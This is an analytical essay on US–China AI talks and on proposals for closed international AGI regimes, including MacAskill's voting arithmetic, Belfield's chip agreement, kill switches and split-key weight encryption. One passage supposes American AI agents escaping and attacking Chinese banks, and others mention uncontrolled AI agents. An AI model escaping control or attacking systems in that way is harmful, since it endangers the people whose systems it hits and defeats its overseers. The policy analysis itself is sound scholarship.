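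A downloaded model still needs chips to run. A small cluster might let a ministry serve a few thousand officials, but it couldn't serve 50 million citizens. Chip controls therefore limit how much a country can use AI more than whether it can use it at all.

### How each side reads the other's safety proposals

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The Americans had tried to keep chip controls out of the discussion, but China treated them as one of the main subjects.

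Mistrust about motives has grown since then, and each side thinks that the other wants limits on AI because it is losing. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish for AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). When the visit ended, Trump said of Chinese interest in safety, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." Although they can't both be ahead, each may be right that the other would like to slow it down.

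Official policy gives each side grounds for suspicion. Bessent has said that a technological lead is the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that a limit on training would serve to protect that lead, especially if the country that restricts the chips proposes it. American officials have a similar reason to be wary of Beijing's preference for a central United Nations role. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on the need for a fairer system, which would presumably leave the United States with less control than it has now.

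Scholars and analysts differ on how much the talks can achieve. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and welcomed a more pragmatic dialogue. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) expected future meetings to limit risks and test commitments without resolving the core conflicts. Neither expects a major agreement soon.

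Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries of the May summit. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington presented it as a package of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. The difference could matter for chip controls. If stability is a list of deals, new export controls are allowed unless a deal forbids them, but if it is a doctrine, the November rule looks like a breach.

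### Attempts to measure trust

In a Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. China was not one of the 25 countries, so the survey doesn't measure how much Americans and Chinese trust each other. Such surveys also can't measure trust among the officials who negotiate.

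Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek came closer to this in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They ran parallel survey experiments with the public in both countries. In a security dilemma, one state arms for defence, its rival takes this for aggression, and both end up less safe. The researchers found evidence of this thinking in both publics. They also asked some participants to consider the situation from the other side's point of view, which is often recommended as a way to reduce mistrust. It helped less than scholars had assumed and could backfire when people felt that the other side threatened their country's identity or goals.

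The experiments cast doubt on the hope that better explanations would be enough to overcome mistrust, although they weren't about AI, and diplomats know more about each other than survey participants do. A Chinese negotiator who fully understands why Washington wants to stay ahead may trust it less as a result.

### The incident hotline and Trump's limits

On 25 and 26 September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but they couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical sentences from the White House and China's State Council, except that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the State Council calls it the "AI" dialogue. Neither government's text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

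As Xi was leaving, Trump ruled out going much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Three days later, he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

The talks continued anyway. On 10 November Bessent said that both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). On the 16th the United States issued the new chip rule, and Trump left for Asia the same day. He met Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent said the two agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a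 vaguer account, reporting that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### Which commitments need little trust

In the assurance game, the hotline requires almost no trust because a government loses almost nothing if it keeps the agreement and the other doesn't. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese banks, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack, even if Beijing had never reported an incident. But a government could easily decide to wait before reporting an accident that the other side hadn't noticed, because the report would reveal a weakness.

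A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often suspended military contacts when it is angry, which is when an incident channel would matter.

The two governments also give up little by promising to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, because neither wants software to start a war without its consent. Each would probably keep the promise even if the other broke it. That makes the promise more believable but less valuable, since it may not change what either army does. Nobody can check whether either side keeps it, and because it covers only "major" decisions, it leaves out many smaller operations.

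Both governments could also cooperate against third parties. Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that nobody controls and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither country gains if a terrorist group gets help with a pathogen. They could share warnings about such groups without revealing how their best models work. Exchanging testing methods is riskier, because a test for dangerous hacking ability also reveals which abilities a government looks for.

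An agreement to limit training or hold back a new model would need much more trust, as well as the kind of inspections that Coe and Vaynman think rivals often refuse. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, consultant George Chen suggests building trust by starting with easy subjects such as farm trade. This could make the two governments more used to bargaining with each other. But buying soybeans isn't a costly signal in Kydd's sense, so the United States would learn very little from it about whether China would stop a secret training run.

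Mistrust may not be the main problem. If the United States would rather be ahead than have both sides hold back, it will refuse limits even when it is certain that China would keep them. Trump's stated reasons fit this view. He said that the United States was leading and that cooperation would hurt its companies, not that China would cheat. Disputes over Taiwan don't come from misunderstandings either.

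Better inspections could persuade a government that fears cheating, but not one that wants to win. The record since September suggests that both motives are present, and that the wish to win is probably stronger in Washington while it believes it leads by a year or more. Washington's view could change quickly if Chinese models caught up, or if an accident on the scale Amodei fears made a lead seem to offer less protection.

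## Proposals for a closed international AI regime

Governments haven't agreed on who may build frontier AI, but several proposals would let a few states decide this for everyone else. Nobody can yet measure who would gain from this or whether outsiders would comply. The proposals do specify who would have a vote, and most draw on nuclear control or Intelsat, so some of their weaknesses are already known.

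### A club of powers

Emery‑Xu and colleagues sort AI governance by who enforces it (professional groups, states or an international body) and by when it intervenes (while developers build a technology, when it spreads, or when people use it). They think only four options could govern what states do with AI in their military sectors:

| Option | How it works | Who has the most advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
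| NPT+ | A few powers keep the technology from spreading and agree on norms for using it | Those powers |
| Verifiable Limits | States or an international agency check that nobody exceeds agreed limits | Any state, up to the limit |
| International Monopoly | One international organisation controls the most advanced AI | The organisation |
| De facto hegemony | One actor gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up | One state or company |

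Hegemony needs no agreement, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is "perhaps not unlikely", so it is a realistic alternative to the other three. A closed regime can look unfair compared with a treaty among equals and still spread power more widely than hegemony would.

NPT+, named after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has three parts. First, a few powers would use export controls, an informal suppliers' group or a treaty to keep AI from spreading. Second, they would agree among themselves on norms for using it. They could start modestly by showing each other their military doctrines for AI, which would not require exposing the systems themselves. Third, they would compensate the states that go without the technology, for instance by letting them use advanced models on the developers' servers without giving them the trained parameters.

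The club would probably include China, since one attraction of NPT+ is that neither China nor the United States would have to limit its own data centres. American chip controls are also a form of non-proliferation, but they exclude China, one of the club's likely founders.

Powerful states favor non-proliferation because it preserves their lead. They also lose less if someone cheats, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. Customs officers can also monitor goods crossing a border more easily than inspectors can monitor work inside a rival's laboratories.

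Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe three obstacles to a closed regime. First, states and companies will try to erode the rules. Excluded states are giving up technology that also has civilian uses, so they will protest if the compensation is too small, and companies inside the club will want to sell it to them. This pressure grows when the danger seems to recede, as it did when the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom. Second, powerful states may stop doing their part. They have reasons to ignore violations by friendly governments, as the nuclear suppliers' exemption for India suggests, and they may tire of providing the rewards and security guarantees that keep others compliant. Third, monitoring is probably harder for AI than for nuclear technology, except perhaps for the chips.

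Even a well-run NPT+ would divide the world into nations that may hold transformative AI and nations that may not. Emery‑Xu and colleagues see "probably no way to avoid a stratified international system" under such an arrangement. They add that economies of scale in AI have already left small nations dependent on large ones. Some stratification would therefore happen without NPT+, but NPT+ would also bar excluded countries from catching up, even if they could afford to.

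NPT+ also does little about a race among the club's own members. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, another warhead was worth little to them, so they could agree to limit how many they had. If every better AI model keeps bringing a large advantage, the members of an AI club will have a reason to skip safety work, even if there are only a few of them.

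### One organisation instead of several powers

Under an International Monopoly, a single international organisation would control the most advanced AI and share its benefits, whereas under NPT+ the United States and China would each keep their own frontier models. The organisation would need to control an essential input, probably advanced chips, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority control uranium. No country would then have enough chips for its own training run, so inspectors would not have to decide whether such runs were permitted.

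The organisation might not need to punish rivals. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that other states would see no point in competing. But a large lead would not be enough if much weaker models could help someone build a biological weapon. In that case, inspectors would have to look for those models worldwide.

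The main danger is that the organisation could seize power itself, or that a group of states could take it over and shut everyone else out. Emery‑Xu and colleagues partly answer this concern by comparing the organisation to an international scientific agency, which couldn't use a nuclear warhead because it would have no missiles. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because a model that is good at hacking could be used with only an internet connection.

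They put more hope in technical "keys", which would prevent a training run from starting until every major power approved it. The United States and China might accept this more readily than other controls, because each would be giving its rival a key to a third party's computers rather than its own. Researchers still have to show that such keys can work.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield combines non-proliferation with a joint project, and uses access to advanced chips as the incentive throughout. The plan has four parts:

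1. Each country regulates training runs that use more than about 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would at first notify the government of such runs, and might later need its approval before training or releasing a model.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, sets common standards, checks compliance and promotes access to AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that doesn't meet the agency's standards.
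4. The United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

The Secure Chips Agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips. Belfield thinks countries couldn't escape it by stockpiling chips, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, at least for a country that wants to stay at the frontier.

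Belfield concedes three downsides. The agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into algorithms that need fewer chips. It would create a hierarchy like that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent that hierarchy. It could also increase tension with China.

Later evidence and policy changes have weakened his replies to these objections. He wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small, but Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for that year was 140,000 smuggled chips. He also argued that the agreement would be less harsh on China than the controls then in place, because those controls cut off all access to advanced chips and the agreement would offer a way to regain it. The United States has since begun to consider H200 sales case by case, so China might now see the agreement as stricter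 than the current controls.

The agency would probably not include China either. Belfield expects that antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage would keep China out. The inspectors would then have no access to the country with the second-largest share of AI computing power, and American companies could complain that they were held back by rules their main foreign competitors ignored.

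The partnership would concentrate power more than any other part of the plan. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to it first, and eventually perhaps only to it, while other developers waited for the previous generation. Belfield acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one and lead to less experimentation and more bureaucracy. He wants Congress and the courts to guard against misuse.

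Allies would help pay for the partnership but probably wouldn't vote in it. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting them, and compares the arrangement to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Without a vote, Japan would have less formal say than the Vatican had in Intelsat, where the Vatican started with 0.05% of the votes.

Allies could still threaten to leave, since in principle they could combine Dutch chip-making machines, East Asian factories, British and Canadian researchers and cheap French or Scandinavian electricity in their own project. Belfield doubts they would, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China. This weakens his case for the partnership. He ranks it above private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but resistance to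 misuse depends a lot on allies being able to restrain Washington.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes a project in which US allies would have votes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join by buying shares. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

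The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would stop training runs that use more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved them. A country outside the project could be in "good standing" if it also stopped such runs and did not attack the members. It would then receive some equity, limited access to models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

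MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controls. This advantage is meant to persuade Washington to join. He calls restricting the founders to a small group unjust to most of the world's population, but suspects that the realistic alternative is American dominance with no foreign votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the compromise, in which other countries get influence over a few important decisions and the United States runs the project day to day. Forethought doesn't currently plan to develop the idea further, and MacAskill has become more hesitant about it.

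Countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity, half of it split equally and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, India would receive about $9 billion, or $6 per person, and Malawi about $400 million, or $18 per person. The United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, though it would also have paid for its shares. The payment could matter a great deal to Malawi's government, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between Malawi and the United States.

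### Counting the votes

Votes follow equity, but companies and individuals who buy shares don't get any:

| Owner | Equity | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only countries |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the vote, could make them alone. It could also block any major decision, since those need two-thirds. Major decisions include the choice of AI company, limits on the values that developers give the model, the release of its parameters, changes to the treaty, and who is in good standing.

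The founder with the largest share of the vote would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The other eight founders hold 15, so the nine together would have the 67% needed to pass anything. Outsiders couldn't block them, because even if China bought the entire 23% for sale and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33%, just short of the third required.

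The United States could also win votes without the support of most of the other founders. If friendly countries bought 15% of the equity, their votes would be enough, just as new members of Intelsat could replace Western Europe's votes. MacAskill's main proposal therefore also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. The United States would need at least five of the other eight, and New Zealand's consent would count as much as Japan's.

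Companies' shares cause a different problem. Suppose companies bought the whole 23%. The result of a vote then depends on which shares count towards the total:

| Shares in the total | American share of the votes | Two-thirds without allies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All equity | 52/100 = 52% | No |
| Equity held by states | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Equity held by member states only | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

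If only states' equity counts toward votes, the founders' consent is the one remaining check on the United States. The United States would have two-thirds of the votes if companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points of equity for sale, or 12 if countries in good standing have no votes either. The project would also sell its shares in stages, so if unsold shares didn't count, the United States could have two-thirds of the votes on the first day.

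The text better supports counting all equity. Forethought gives the United States 52% of the votes, which is correct only if nonvoting shares stay in the total. The two-thirds rule is also meant to constrain American power, which it wouldn't do if the United States could meet it alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise recommends giving each country in the coalition fixed voting power.

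The draft treaty at the end of the proposal has no rule for counting shares that carry no vote, and it omits the rule about the founders' consent. An American negotiator could therefore argue for a recount among states, and the treaty as drafted would leave no check. One added sentence could settle the count by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not its owner may vote, but this would make deadlock more likely. If companies held 23% and countries in good standing couldn't vote, only the founders, with 67%, could vote, and almost any of them could block a major decision.

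The draft is equally unclear about countries in good standing. They hold equity, which determines votes, but the draft lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, so countries in good standing probably wouldn't vote. Even if they did, they wouldn't sit on the board unless they had also invested, because each board member represents a country with more than 1% of the investment. New Zealand, one of the eight smaller founders, might not get a seat either. If those founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have only about 0.2%.

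### A coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a looser arrangement in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Like-minded democracies would start a coalition, share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI, defend each other against hostile AI, and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

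Amodei wants membership in the coalition to become steadily more attractive and life outside it "less and less attractive". This strategy deliberately uses what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, because the coalition would make staying out worse than it is now. Amodei argues that the stakes justify it, because a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and powerful AI could make a dictatorship permanent. His company, Anthropic, would also benefit, since denying chips to China would hold back some of its main competitors.

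The proposal has no voting rule or inspectorate, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. This makes joining easier, but the coalition would have trouble applying its standards to its strongest member. If the United States used AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens, the other members could protest or expel it. If they expelled it, they would lose access to much of the technology they had joined to get.

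Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a coalition would lack verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, including laboratories in countries the members don't trust, and people have less reason to follow rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences and so would suffer badly from an attack.

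The point about verification is stronger, because a coalition without China can restrict China's purchases but has no right to inspect what it builds. The point about legitimacy is less certain, because outsiders have often complied with rules they considered unfair. Most states kept their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons because their neighbours did too, and many changed their banking laws because they needed dollars. But a coalition without China would depend more on outsiders' willing cooperation, because they could use Chinese models instead.

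Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. He admits that this would be hard, since the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 after years of negotiation. He proposes designing inspections early, though good designs wouldn't help much if the US government refuses to let the UN restrict American models.

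### Selling shares to the world

In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom suggests spreading ownership through the stock market instead of a treaty. In one version, a public company in the United States develops AGI under government regulation and sells shares to people all over the world. Foreign governments, including those of America's rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. A country wouldn't need an invitation from a group of founders to own part of the company.

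However, owning shares need not bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some carry 10, and founder shares carry 1,000. If the company had 900 million ordinary shares, 99 million with 10 votes and one million founder shares, the founder shares would be 0.1% of the total but carry 35% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but this structure would let a company distribute the profits widely without doing the same for votes.

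One commenter, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for the founders and first investors of AI companies, who he thought had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily. Such a tax would mainly help people in the country that collects it. Malawi's government couldn't tax an American founder, and it might not be able to afford many shares.

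Bostrom also argues that the model creates a double veto, because both the company and its host government would have to agree to a project, while a government-run programme would need only the government's agreement. But the company and the government would be in the same country, so foreigners' protection would depend mostly on the host government respecting their property.

### Which safeguards would hold

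All of these plans except hegemony include some protection for weaker members or outsiders. The value of that protection depends on who could enforce it once the strongest member, probably the United States, has the technology. States often keep agreements because they expect others to retaliate if they don't. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that a state with transformative AI might need to break an agreement only once, because afterwards nobody could retaliate.

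Supermajority rules are the easiest safeguard to evade. They stop the United States from making certain decisions in the project's name, such as releasing a model or changing the treaty, but American officials could still enter a data centre in Virginia and copy a model. Allies could respond by refusing to supply chips or chip-making machines, so the rules have some force while the United States needs those supplies. They will have much less if AI helps American companies replace the allied suppliers.

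A date for renegotiation has the same weakness, and may come too late. MacAskill's proposed treaty calls for a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It has no provision for what happens if the talks fail. The old shares would presumably stay in force, and the United States could block any amendment. Intelsat's other members won better terms in the 1970s because the United States still needed their telephone networks and ground stations. Five years after AGI, the allies might have nothing comparable to withhold.

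Renegotiation would work better if it came before AGI, for instance when a model first passed an agreed test. The treaty could also cut the American share automatically if the talks failed, so that Washington would no longer benefit from delay. The United States could still ignore the clause, but it would have to break the treaty openly instead of waiting.

Equity protects outsiders only if the project makes a profit and pays it out. If the American government used the models at cost for weapons research or to run its own agencies, it could benefit enormously while leaving little profit to distribute. An outsider that wasn't paid would have to sue in an American court or go to a tribunal that Washington could ignore. When Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine, Russia legally owned the money but didn't get it back. In the outsider's decision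 model, r (the estimated chance that members will deliver) should therefore be low for equity.

Splitting control of the model's parameters, or weights, depends less on courts. MacAskill proposes encrypting them and giving each founder part of the key, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock the model. In the simplest version of a well-known method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the key, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve can raise the number needed to six.

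The encryption protects a stored model much better than one in use. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Specialised hardware can hide the decrypted weights from a machine's operator, but a government with physical control of the machine and access to its designers would have a good chance of bypassing that protection. The AI companies that MacAskill suggests hiring are also American or have most of their staff in the United States. Even without the weights, the United States might be able to train the model again.

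Kill switches would let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres. Their main weakness is that the host could disconnect them. Belfield describes a better version, in which chips slow down or stop unless they keep receiving signed permission from another party, so cutting the connection would also slow or stop the chips. This would not affect a copy of the model that someone had already moved to ordinary chips, so the other founders would have to act before that happened.

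The switches would also let any founder stop the project by mistake or for political gain. If each of the nine had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 17%. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. That would limit the harm from a mistake, but the American chips would keep running even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

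Split keys and data centres outside the United States may together be the most useful protection in MacAskill's plan. If the United States seized its half of the computers, the other eight founders would still have the other half, and they would need only six of their eight key parts to unlock the model. Breaking the agreement would therefore not give the United States a monopoly. Belfield's partnership would not protect allies in this way, because its data centres would be in the United States under American security.

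Even then, the allies would have to be willing to run the model against American wishes. The United States has troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and all eight governments rely on it for defence to some degree. The allies would also need enough engineers of their own to keep the system working after the Americans left.
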